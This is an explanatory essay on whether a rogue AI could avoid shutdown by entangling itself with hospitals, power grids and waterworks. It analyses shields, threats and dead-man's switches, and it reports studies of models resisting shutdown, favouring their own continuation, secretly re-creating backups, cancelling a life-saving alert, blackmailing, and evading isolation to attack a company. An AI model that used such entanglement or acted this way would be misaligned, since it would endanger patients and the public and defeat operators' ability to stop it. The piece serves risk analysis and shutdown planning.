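# Could a rogue AI shield itself from shutdown by entangling itself with life-critical systems?

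## How life-critical services and advanced AI are run and switched off

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend and acts outside their control. The obvious remedy is to switch it off, but the AI could have entangled itself with a life-critical system, such as a hospital, power grid, waterworks or medicine supply chain. A system is life-critical if its failure can kill people within hours, days or weeks. An entanglement is any link that makes removing the AI harm the people who depend on the system. Its shielding value is how much it lowers or delays the authorities' willingness to shut the AI down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough, along with distributed computing and the difficulty of detection.

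In a hypothetical case, officials in some region decide to stop an AI that is spending money and renting computers without permission. They trace it to two commercial data centres. The owner of the first says the same machines hold the patient records of nine hospitals, and the grid company reports that the AI has working passwords for its dispatchers' software. The officials can still order a shutdown, but they can't find out that night how many patients it would endanger or how long the dispatchers could manage by telephone.

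This scene is fiction, and nobody has documented a real case, but exercises have come near it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which a simulated US National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. How bad such a committee's position would be depends a good deal on engineering, namely what keeps a service going from minute to minute and what exactly the committee would be switching off.

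### One water pump, layer by layer

In a system that fills a town's water tower, the bottom layer is the physical equipment, which consists of a pump, its motor, a valve and a water-level gauge. The local controller, a small computer in a cabinet beside them, runs a repeating loop. It reads the water level from the gauge, compares it with a target (say four metres), and starts the motor if the level is too low. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its 2023 guide to operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment) that each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes.

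A water company has many such sites, which operators monitor from a central control room. A server there polls each site at a fixed interval, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, displays the readings and sends out new targets when the operators want them. The controller in the cabinet by the pump then runs the pump to meet the target. Many field devices have enough programming to act without instructions from the control room. If the connection fails, a controller that still holds its last target may well keep filling the tower, with nobody in the control room able to see it.

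The layer above the control room is the office network, where staff send bills, plan maintenance and read email. The pump can run without it. NIST advises companies to separate the office network from the operational one with firewalls or one-way gateways. This is a form of isolation, which means cutting or limiting the connections between a system and other networks so that problems cannot spread between them. In practice, the separation is often less complete. One layout in NIST's guide, which NIST drew to show the parts and not as a secure design, gives the office network access to every control centre and lets technicians connect to the field sites remotely.

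The last piece is the safety system, which has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the equipment. It trips the plant (forces it into a safe state) when a reading crosses a preset limit. Full safety systems are found mostly in refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants; for a water pump, a pressure switch that cuts the motor before a pipe bursts would do the same job. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from everything else, so that a fault in the ordinary controls could not disable them. Some newer designs communicate with the ordinary controls, so their independence needs checking.

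A service can fail dangerously even when all its safety devices work. Safety systems protect the plant and the people near it, and for most plants the safe state is "stopped". A tripped pump delivers no water, and a generator that trips to protect itself takes its power off the grid. NIST describes how such a loss can spread: a communications failure leaves the controllers of a transmission network unable to monitor it, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches water treatment and fuel pipelines.

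If the town loses its control system, it needs a fallback, which is a staffed and tested way to continue the service without that system, perhaps at a lower level. Control engineers recognise a manual mode, in which people operate the process entirely by hand. At the water tower, someone can drive out, read the gauge and press a button. Other processes need corrections faster or more regularly than a person can make them, and NIST notes that these may require automatic controllers.

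These layers already use AI, though mostly not the kind people mean when they talk about rogue AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security agencies, from seven countries in all, issued joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It describes small predictive models near the equipment that flag a failing bearing or an odd reading. Large language models, which power chatbots and AI agents, typically run in the office network, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for a plant. The guidance gives advice and describes typical use, but it does not survey what plants actually run. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, which would weaken the fallback without anyone deciding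 to remove it.

An AI confined to a utility's office systems can still affect physical equipment. In *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. Someone tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator carries it out. In this scenario the assistant can't operate the breakers itself and affects the grid only through the operator, who can refuse its recommendation.

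### What a hospital needs its network for

Hospitals are easier to describe by function because they don't divide into neat layers as a waterworks does. Surgery, childbirth and bedside nursing depend on people, electricity, oxygen, water and supplies. Ventilators and defibrillators have their own electronics and will run without a connection to the hospital's computers. So will a typical infusion pump, although a nurse may have to type in a dose that the network would otherwise have sent.

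Scanners and laboratory analysers depend partly on the network. They may still produce an image or a blood result when it is down, but somebody has to go to the machine to read the result, which would normally be sent to the doctor electronically. Bedside monitors still sound their alarms, but the central screen that lets one nurse watch a whole ward goes blank. Radiotherapy is more dependent on the network because the treatment machine needs each patient's plan and usually fetches it from a server. Some functions can barely operate without the network: the electronic record with its allergies and past results, medication orders, the appointment list, and messages to other hospitals.

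A hospital's heating, ventilation, fire alarms, lighting and door locks often run on a building automation system, which is operational technology like the pump controller. NIST notes that the server that controls which badges open which doors may be on site or in the cloud, so a door can depend on a data centre elsewhere.

### What there is to switch off

The word "AI" covers several things that officials would have to deal with separately. The central one is the model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers until the network performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with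 a chat interface, web access and other software. Some of the software around a model, which developers call scaffolding, lets the model plan ahead, pursue goals and act on the world.

An AI model's weights produce output only when a computer loads them into its chips' memory and runs the calculations. One set of weights can support many running copies at once. To affect anything outside its own machine, a running copy needs tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it control other computers. A water company's controller will accept a valid password whether it came from an engineer or an AI.

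Frontier models, the most capable of their day, run in data centres full of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Customers mostly use the model over the internet and never hold the weights, and a popular model runs in several data centres at the same time. With open-weight models, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them, so copies run on machines the developer neither owns nor knows about. AI systems also depend on a wider supply chain, in which Thapa and colleagues include data sources, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. They point out that a compromise in this chain can affect otherwise unrelated organisations.

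Deleting one copy of an AI model need not remove the others. If a technician ends the program on one server, the weights remain on that server's disk and someone can start the program again. Wiping the disk removes those weights but doesn't affect identical weights in another building or in any backup.

Whether an AI could spread copies of itself without help is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, in at least one laboratory study, a model given the chance had copied what it was told were its own weights to new servers. They also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. That second finding is ten months old and may no longer hold. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was citing new research that described agents with high levels of cyber autonomy.

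### Five places to make the cut

The narrowest option is to stop one running copy of the AI. An operator ends the program, and everything else in the building keeps running. The AI's other copies also keep running, and its stored weights and accounts remain. The public loses whatever useful work that one copy was doing.

Officials can also close an account by revoking the passwords and keys the AI uses. The copy of the AI may keep running, but it can no longer operate whatever the account controlled, and the pump keeps working to its last target. Accounts that nobody has linked to the AI stay open. If the account is shared, the hospital software that logs in with the same key also stops.

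Shutting down a data centre stops every copy of the AI running there, but copies elsewhere continue. It also cuts off every other customer who has no second site. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, places measures up to the disruption of a single data centre in the lowest of three classes of response, and expects a jump in scale beyond that. If shutting one data centre did not end an incident, copies would probably be running in many places, so shutting two or three would seldom be enough.

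Cutting a network isolates copies of an AI but doesn't destroy them. A machine that holds the weights will keep running them as long as it has electricity, though it can't reach anything beyond the cut. Local controllers in waterworks and substations can keep working for the same reason, but a hospital whose records are stored in a distant data centre loses access to them. Partial cuts are feasible, but Gruetzemacher cites the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's judgement that a complete worldwide cut would be particularly difficult.

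An AI can't run without electricity, but data centres commonly keep batteries and diesel generators for blackouts. Cutting the public grid would darken homes and stop pumps well before it stopped the AI, unless somebody also shut down the generators on site. Even then, the AI's weights would still be on the disks when the power returned. Gruetzemacher puts shutting down power and production in the highest class of response, expects it to harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and would reserve it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

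A broader shutdown reaches more copies of an AI but also disrupts more hospitals and waterworks. Separability here means how quickly, and with how little harm, people can remove an AI while the service continues. It is higher when officials know which copies and accounts to close. An AI that had never been connected to a hospital could still gain some protection by being spread so widely that only a broad shutdown would reach it.

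None of the five is guaranteed to be final. Containment means stopping a rogue AI from acting or spreading, whether or not that destroys it, and Gruetzemacher argues that if containment is lifted while the AI survives, the original problem returns. In his thought experiment, an AI hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once the emergency measures end. He acknowledges that the revived system might be painfully slow. Still, the possibility of revival means that the length of an outage matters as much as its breadth, because a hospital that can manage for a day without its network may not manage for a month. A kill switch, meaning a way to stop an AI together with the authority and procedure for using it, would also have to cover the period after the AI is stopped.

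### When an AI counts as out of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so a rogue AI that a technician can shut down in a minute would not count. They focus on active loss of control, in which the AI undermines oversight, and set aside the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds, and its definition requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

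The first definition depends heavily on the word "costly". Gruetzemacher bases a whole scheme on the difference between costly and impossible recovery, since response plans make sense only where recovery is possible. An AI that uses a hospital to shield itself from shutdown belongs on the costly side, because officials can reach the off switch but using it would harm patients. The amount of harm depends on the hospital as much as on the AI. If the same AI were in a region whose hospitals can work on paper for a week and whose grid company has rehearsed running by hand, removing it might be an ordinary, unpleasant incident that meets nobody's definition of lost control.

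Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues think an active loss of control requires an AI with the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They judge the deployment by how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids, for example), what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Some experts they cite find catastrophic outcomes implausible, while others think human extinction is possible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios and treats this as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. Shielding also requires that the AI be entangled with a service that has no adequate fallback, and that the authorities be unwilling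 to accept the harm of cutting it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a chain does not automatically support the whole pathway.

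## Four ways an AI could be entangled with a life-critical service

An AI could become entangled with a life-critical service, such as a hospital or a waterworks, in four ways. It may share hardware with the service, so that switching off the machine stops both. It may perform a function the service needs, such as deciding each day which power plants should run. It may control the service, meaning that the equipment will respond to its commands, whether or not it normally sends any. Or it may have set up a dead-man's switch, which automatically causes harm when its owner stops sending a regular signal. One AI can have several of these links at once, and each needs its own remedy. For example, moving a hospital's records to servers in another building may mean the hospital no longer shares hardware with the AI, but it doesn't disarm a dead-man's switch.

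Function and control are easy to confuse because an AI that runs a plant has both. But an AI can have a function without control, as when it drafts a schedule that engineers must approve, or control without a function, as when it holds a stolen password that it has never used. In a crisis scenario from RAND, a US research organisation, AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power supplies.

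The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes the original dead-man's switch as a fail-safe that triggers when a human operator becomes incapacitated, and gives the Soviet "dead hand" nuclear deterrent as the famous example. It proposes using the same principle to stop an AI by default when something has compromised its system. A rogue AI would reverse the roles by setting up a switch that causes harm if the AI stops responding.

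People have already built dead-man's switches against their employers. The US Justice Department's August 2025 press release *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes a software developer at a company in Ohio whose responsibilities and system access shrank in a 2018 reorganisation. He planted code, which prosecutors called a "kill switch", that checked whether his own account was still active and would lock out every other user if it wasn't. When the company put him on leave in September 2019, the code disrupted the work of thousands of users around the world.

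### The removal test

The same question applies to all four forms. If the AI disappeared now, along with everything officials would have to switch off to remove it, who would be harmed, how, and after how long?

To plan a fallback, a grid company needs to know the mechanism, not just that the grid depends on AI. If the dispatchers would have no schedule after midnight, for example, the fallback has to supply one. The delay before harm starts is the time available for arranging a replacement. Harm that starts after three days leaves three days to find paper forms, extra staff or another supplier.

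The part about everything else officials would have to switch off covers shared hardware. If only the AI vanished from a shared machine, the hospital's software would keep running. It therefore helps to consider two cases, removing the AI alone and removing it along with the surrounding equipment. If only the second would harm anyone, a more precise way of finding and removing the AI would eliminate the harm. If both would, precision won't help, and someone has to replace the AI's work or disarm whatever it left behind.

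Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to intervene, yet find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. They would judge a delegation of work to AI by whether people can reverse it in practice. Two of the priorities that Thapa and colleagues set for infrastructure operators would help to establish this in advance: inventories of what depends on AI, and exercises in which staff run the service in a degraded state.

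### Shields and threats

A shield is harm that the shutdown itself causes, unlike a threat, which is harm that the AI chooses to inflict, perhaps to stop officials from shutting it down.

A threat and a shield call for nearly opposite responses. An AI has to be running to carry out a threat, so a fast and complete shutdown ends the danger. With a shield, the harm begins when the AI stops, and a fast shutdown can make it worse because a hospital that depends on the AI has had no time to prepare. Officials who mistook a threat for a shield might spend hours arranging a gradual transition while the AI was still free to act. If they mistook a shield for a threat, they might abruptly shut down an AI that was keeping a power grid in balance.

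An AI could protect itself with a dead-man's switch, which triggers a harm the AI chose in advance if it is shut down. The switch can work even if the AI no longer exists by then. Unlike ordinary dependence, it is something engineers can disarm without replacing any service.

A recent piece of human-made malware shows how this works. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a worm that appeared in August 2026 in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers and used them to spread. It also installed a small program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen key to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, still worked. If GitHub rejected the key, the program ran whatever command the attacker had supplied. Security teams normally revoke stolen keys as soon as they discover a theft, which in this case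 would have triggered the attacker's command.

The safe procedure was to disconnect the machine from the network first. Without a connection, the machine could not receive a rejection from GitHub, so the trap was not triggered, and the data theft stopped too. The team could then copy the evidence, remove the checking program and only then revoke the keys.

This order doesn't work for every design. Datadog Security Labs analysed an earlier worm of the same family, which tried to delete the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data. Disconnecting an infected machine could therefore have triggered the deletion. Disconnection could also trigger any switch that waits for a regular signal, because a cut cable stops the signal just as the owner's death would. Officials who knew only that some switch existed would have no single first step that was safe in every case.

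These switches could damage data on the computers they had infected. A switch that stopped a water pump would also need a way to command the pump, so a dead-man's switch against a life-critical system usually requires some control over that system.

### Five hard cases

The cases that follow are hypothetical. In the first, a rogue AI has hidden a copy of itself on a server that also stores a hospital's medication orders. Deleting the copy would harm no patients, but if officials seized the server, nurses would lose the orders at once, and a missed or doubled dose could follow within hours. The outcome therefore depends on whether a technician can find and delete the copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes this kind of tracing, for example by internet address, among the measures authorities would need in an emergency.

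According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), really strong AI systems run across multiple computers. A copy on a single hospital server would therefore more plausibly be a stored file of weights, or one part of a larger running system, than a complete, working frontier AI. Deleting a stored file harms nobody. If the AI announced the copy to deter officials, they would also learn where to look for it.

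A rogue AI and a hospital might both be customers of the same cloud region, a group of data centres that one provider runs in the same area. Neither may know that the other exists. The hospital would be unaffected if only the AI were shut down, but if the provider closed the whole region, the hospital would immediately lose access to its records, and harm would follow when its staff could no longer cope on paper. Providers keep separate accounts for separate customers, so in principle they can stop the AI's machines and leave the hospital's running. This is harder if the AI rents machines under many false names, or has broken into the software the provider uses to manage the region, because nobody can then tell which machines it controls.

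Next, suppose a grid company uses a model to decide, a day ahead, which power plants will run and at what output. If the model were shut down at noon, the plants could keep following the existing schedule, with dispatchers making corrections, until it ran out at midnight. If nobody could write another by then, supply would stop matching demand and the company might have to cut off some customers, including people who depend on medical equipment at home. Shutting the AI down carefully would not prevent this, because the grid would still have no schedule. But if older software can produce a cruder schedule by midnight, the only harm may be a higher fuel bill.

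The copy of the model that schedules the power plants may be behaving well while another copy has gone rogue elsewhere. If the developer no longer trusts any copy and considers withdrawing the model everywhere, the grid's dependence on the well-behaved copy also protects the rogue one, even though the rogue copy has never had any contact with the grid.

By contrast, stolen credentials at a waterworks would let an AI threaten the town but wouldn't protect it from shutdown. If the AI vanished, the pump would keep filling the tower to its last target, and the town would be safer than before. The operators should therefore revoke the credentials quickly, provided they have checked for a dead-man's switch. If the AI had also changed the staff's own passwords, however, its disappearance would leave nobody in the control room able to set a new target. The town could then run short of water once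 demand outgrew the old target, unless someone drove out to work the pump by hand.

Finally, an AI might falsely claim to have planted dead-man's switches in forty hospitals. Shutting it down would harm nobody, but officials could still hesitate until they had ruled out the claim. Marinho describes the same uncertainty with the npm worm, whose attacker could remotely change the hidden command to destroy data, reinstall the malware or do "nothing at all".

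The true answer to the removal test may therefore differ from the one officials can reach in the time they have, and how well the AI is shielded depends on the answer they reach. A successful bluff can shield an AI even if no service depends on it. An undiscovered dependence is arguably worse for patients, because it doesn't deter officials from shutting the AI down and the shutdown then harms patients.

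### Ordinary deployment and hostile action

Of the four forms, only the dead-man's switch always requires the AI or a human accomplice to act with hostile intent. An AI can share hardware with a hospital by renting a machine in the same data centre or by breaking in. An AI that performs a needed function usually does so because an organisation decided to rely on it. A utility may give an AI control to save labour, or the AI may take it without permission.

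*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between two scenarios in its review of catastrophic risks. In the first, people deliberately deploy a highly capable model in a critical system, such as a power grid, and later lose control of that system. In the second, the AI integrates itself into various systems because doing so serves its other goals.

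Links that people created on purpose should be easier to find, since they leave contracts, invoices and network diagrams, but they may also be harder to undo. A waterworks can cancel a stolen password in minutes, while a grid company that has relied on a scheduling model for ten years may have nobody left who remembers how to do the job without it. Gruetzemacher calls such a gradual loss of control "slow capture" and classifies it as accidental, because it can happen without any AI intending it. A rogue AI that appeared later could exploit that dependence without having created it.

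### From "dependence" to "entrenchment"

Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023) already contains the distinction between a shield and a threat, under other names. The essay grew out of a visit to the UK foreign ministry, where officials wanted to know whether they could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut answered by listing six properties that make a system hard to unplug, including dependence and defence.

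He used "dependence" to mean roughly that a system is too big to fail, as people say of some banks. Removing it would damage other valuable things that rely on it. People who value those things therefore have a reason to oppose the removal, which makes it unclear who the "we" in the essay's title is. Defence covers weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection, which a system might use immediately or hold in reserve against any attempt to disable it. Holding them in reserve is the closest thing in the essay to a dead-man's switch.

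Sourbut thought developers would have a clear incentive to build dependence, at least while they competed for market share, whereas defence was more likely to come from the AI. He expected dependence to cause the earliest trouble, and suspected that emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need. A reader's comment beneath the essay linked dependence and defence in a scenario where society comes to rely on many narrow AI systems until shutting them down is unthinkable. A more general AI then emerges among them and inherits their position.

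Control became prominent later that year in a paper written for the UK's AI Safety Summit. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, people might hand critical roles to a misaligned AI and realise the danger only when it controlled critical infrastructure and had become too difficult to stop.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario, called a strike, that combines shield and threat. It is one of the possibilities the paper wants developers to rule out when they make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, AI systems have become so integral to hospitals, electric grids or the food supply that shutting them down would do great damage. The systems privately threaten to take the infrastructure down unless the developers help them copy their weights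 to the outside, so the developers risk a catastrophe whether they give in or refuse.

The word "strike" describes only part of this threat. Workers on strike withdraw their labour, and AI systems that merely stopped working would cause much the same outage as a shutdown. Officials would then have little more to lose by removing them. Systems that could also wreck equipment would keep some leverage. Clymer and colleagues also classify the strike as a collective strategy, which needs many AI systems to act together. A developer could try to rule it out by showing that the systems cannot coordinate without detection, or that nothing is likely to make so many of them go rogue at once.

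*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper by lawyers, warns that it may be impossible to shut down an AI integrated into power grids, communications and finance without disrupting civilisation. It also quotes a legislative clause that would require developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

In 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed rating a hostile AI by its strategic capability and its "systemic entrenchment", meaning how deeply it is embedded in critical infrastructure. The two ratings help match the response to the danger. A highly capable AI that has just escaped and has no redundant infrastructure yet is vulnerable for a short time. The worst case is an AI that is both sophisticated and deeply entrenched. The framework also accounts for shared hardware, because officials who do not know which data centres and networks an AI is using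 may have to disrupt them indiscriminately, including ones that hospitals use.

Entrenchment, however, is broader than entanglement. One of his scenarios is a swarm of modestly capable AI agents that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices, which makes them hard to eradicate. Losing the swarm alone would not harm any patients. The scheduling model, by contrast, might run in a single building where officials could find it within minutes, but if they shut it down, the grid would need a replacement by midnight.

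## The argument that entanglement would deter a shutdown

Entanglement protects an AI only if officials respond to it by holding back. The argument that they would has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI acts to avoid shutdown.
2. It can become entangled with a life-critical system.
3. Removing it would then cause grave harm that nobody can quickly avert.
4. The authorities know this.
5. They therefore hold back.

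Dependence on an AI can deter a shutdown even if the AI does nothing to avoid one. A grid company that can't write tomorrow's schedule without a model has a reason to keep the model running, whatever the model's aims. But an AI that acts to avoid shutdown might seek out such dependence, hide it, or add threats of its own.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Officials might know that a shutdown would kill patients and order it anyway, because they expect the AI to kill more people if it keeps running. Whether they should hold back depends on how the two harms compare.

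### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

The theoretical argument is older than the experiments. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any definite objective will fail at it if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence.

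Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this overlooks the AI's other goals. If it also gives weight to people's wishes or welfare, it might lose more than it gains by resisting shutdown. He discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Given six assumptions about how an agent chooses, the agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what would follow. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether AI systems in general would resist shutdown, because that depends on what a particular system prefers.

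Conitzer proposes to exploit this by giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its secondary one. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with an off switch between them. An AI too weak to break out of the inner sandbox would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would break out, reach the switch and turn itself off. Premise one would be false of such a system, but Conitzer points out that people might still rely on the AI for years, perhaps for their survival, before it worked out how to shut itself down.

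### What the shutdown experiments found

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was also told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

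The wording and placement of instructions strongly affected whether models resisted shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, who found that three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This is hard to explain by a drive to survive. A likelier explanation is that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and often prioritized the first.

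A later experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), removed some of this ambiguity. It inserted a stop request at ten points in each of a set of recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, and gave the agents a way to check the request's digital signature so that they could tell their real operator from an impostor. The experiment comprised 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request and 150 tasks. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The worst result for any model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, stayed at or below 1.1% throughout.

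Without the signature check, the rates were often much higher. Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23% on the second set of tasks, and Qwen's to 47.5%. Some agents also stopped when they shouldn't have. When Biyani and colleagues hid a fake stop order in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. An AI that runs part of a waterworks would need to obey real stop orders and ignore fake ones, since an attacker who could stop it with a forged message could also stop the service.

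Nobody's life depended on any of the tasks, and the non-compliant agents mostly gave reasons related to the job or the request. Some doubted that the request was genuine, some put the task first, and others said they were nearly finished. One agent, told to stop because its budget was running out, decided to "quickly apply the fix" before the money was gone. However, stated reasons don't establish motives, and on one set of tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

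Experiments on other kinds of behaviour give higher figures. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which models misbehaved to resist shutdown about 16% of the time, among the lowest rates for any motive tested. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered every question twice with the same performance figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Most models reversed their advice to favour their own side in more than 40% of the scenarios, with rates ranging from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

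This result bears directly on entanglement because of the arguments the models used. When cast as the system in use, they often invented switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when cast as the replacement. The effect was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. Part of it may be role-play, since a model told that it is a candidate for a job may simply argue for that candidate. Either way, a grid company that asks its scheduling model how dangerous it would be to remove it may get an exaggerated answer, and so overestimate how well entanglement protects the model from shutdown.

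The clearest example of an AI preparing to survive shutdown comes from a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). An agent instructed to accept shutdown gracefully backed up its memory files to a public site. When its operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly made another. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce misbehaviour, so the result shows that such conduct is possible, but not how common it is.

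An incident outside a simulation shows the need for caution in inferring an AI's motive from its behaviour. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test evaded the measures meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Independent investigators, whose findings Perez summarises, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. There was no sign that they were trying to avoid shutdown. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before learning its source.

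### The simulated emergency

A rogue AI that threatened a hospital would have to be willing to let people die. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes a 2025 simulation in which Anthropic tested something like this. Each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company and learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it. The model monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. Kyle then became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the automated call for help had to pass through the model.

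On average, the models cancelled the alert in about 60% of runs. The rate was 65% for Claude Opus 4, 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived". The designers had deliberately left few options between accepting replacement and harming someone. Some models may also have recognised the scene as a test, but Salib argues that this is not very reassuring, because the models behaved better when they suspected a test.

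The experiment shows that some models would let a simulated person die, but it doesn't test deterrence. The model got rid of the man who planned to replace it by cancelling the alert. It made no demand, so nobody had to decide whether to back down. A companion test was closer to the shielding argument, because the model could threaten to expose Kyle's affair unless he called off the replacement. Five leading models made that threat in 79 to 96% of runs.

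Developers have since replaced the models that produced these results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. Much of the improvement came from training that explained why some actions are better than others. The three tests don't include the trapped executive, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested. A score of zero may also partly reflect a model recognising that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

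Shutdown avoidance therefore looks like something that training can strengthen or largely remove. Developers have reason to expect most of their models to stop when told to. Officials facing a rogue AI have much less reason to expect this, because its training has presumably already failed in some way. Thorstad adds that none of Schlatter's tests involved serious harm, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

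### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose officials can shut an AI down today or spend a week preparing a fallback first. They should shut it down now if the expected loss from waiting exceeds the harm that waiting would avert. In symbols, they should act now if

p × D > H₀ − H₁

where p is the chance that the AI causes a disaster during the week, D is the number of deaths in that disaster, H₀ is the number of deaths from an immediate shutdown, and H₁ is the number from a shutdown after a week's preparation.

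The following figures are invented. A shutdown kills 100 people a day until a fallback works. With no preparation, the fallback takes 60 days to get working, so 6,000 people die. After a week's preparation, it takes three days, and 300 die. Waiting a week therefore averts 5,700 deaths. A disaster caused by the AI would kill one million people.

Officials should shut the AI down now if the weekly risk of disaster is above 0.57%, because waiting would then lead to more expected deaths than it averts. At 2% a week, waiting leads to 20,000 expected deaths, far more than it averts. At 0.01% a week, it leads to 100, so officials should prepare first.

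Entanglement affects only the right-hand side of the inequality, so a high enough risk will always outweigh it. At a 2% risk, a week's delay is justified only if preparation would avert more than 20,000 deaths. At 100 deaths a day, an unprepared outage would have to last more than 200 days to cause that many.

Even at the lower risk, entanglement would delay a shutdown by a week or two but not prevent it. Once the fallback can be ready in three days, a second week of preparation can save at most 300 more lives, while the delay adds 100 expected deaths. If the second week would save fewer than 100 lives, officials should go ahead with the shutdown.

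If preparation could not get a fallback built any faster, officials would lose their reason to wait. They would have to choose between shutting the AI down, which would kill 6,000 people, and leaving it running indefinitely. At 0.01% a week, the accumulated risk reaches 6,000 expected deaths after about 60 weeks. Officials who expected the AI to stay dangerous for longer than that would do better to shut it down at once, unless they hoped to make it safe by some other means.

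In practice, the hard part is estimating p. The two risks in the example differ by a factor of 200, and there is no record of past cases to base an estimate on. The estimate must also allow for the possibility that the AI is harmless and officials have misread the evidence. Two reasonable advisers could agree on every hospital statistic and still recommend opposite actions because they disagree about p.

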